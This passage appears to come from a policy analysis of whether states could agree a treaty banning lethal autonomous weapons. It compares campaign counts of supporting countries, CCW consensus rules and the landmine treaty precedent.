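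It is hard to say how many countries would sign a binding treaty. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) gives the campaign's total of 130 in favour of one, and the campaign counted more than 95 that spoke in support during the conference. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had found only about 70 ready to negotiate from the experts' text, 66 of them members of the CCW. The campaign has an interest in high numbers, but even 66 is over half of the CCW's 128 members.

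Because decisions require consensus, that majority cannot adopt anything by itself. It could move the negotiations to the General Assembly, or write a treaty outside the UN, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997. The usual objection is that the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons would not join. The landmine treaty is mixed evidence. Most countries joined, and many destroyed their stockpiles, but Russia, China and the United States stayed out, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states began to leave because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably face the same pressure sooner, since an army can add autonomy to its drones with a software update, and its neighbours might not find out until a war. The experts' next session begins in Geneva on 1 March 2027.
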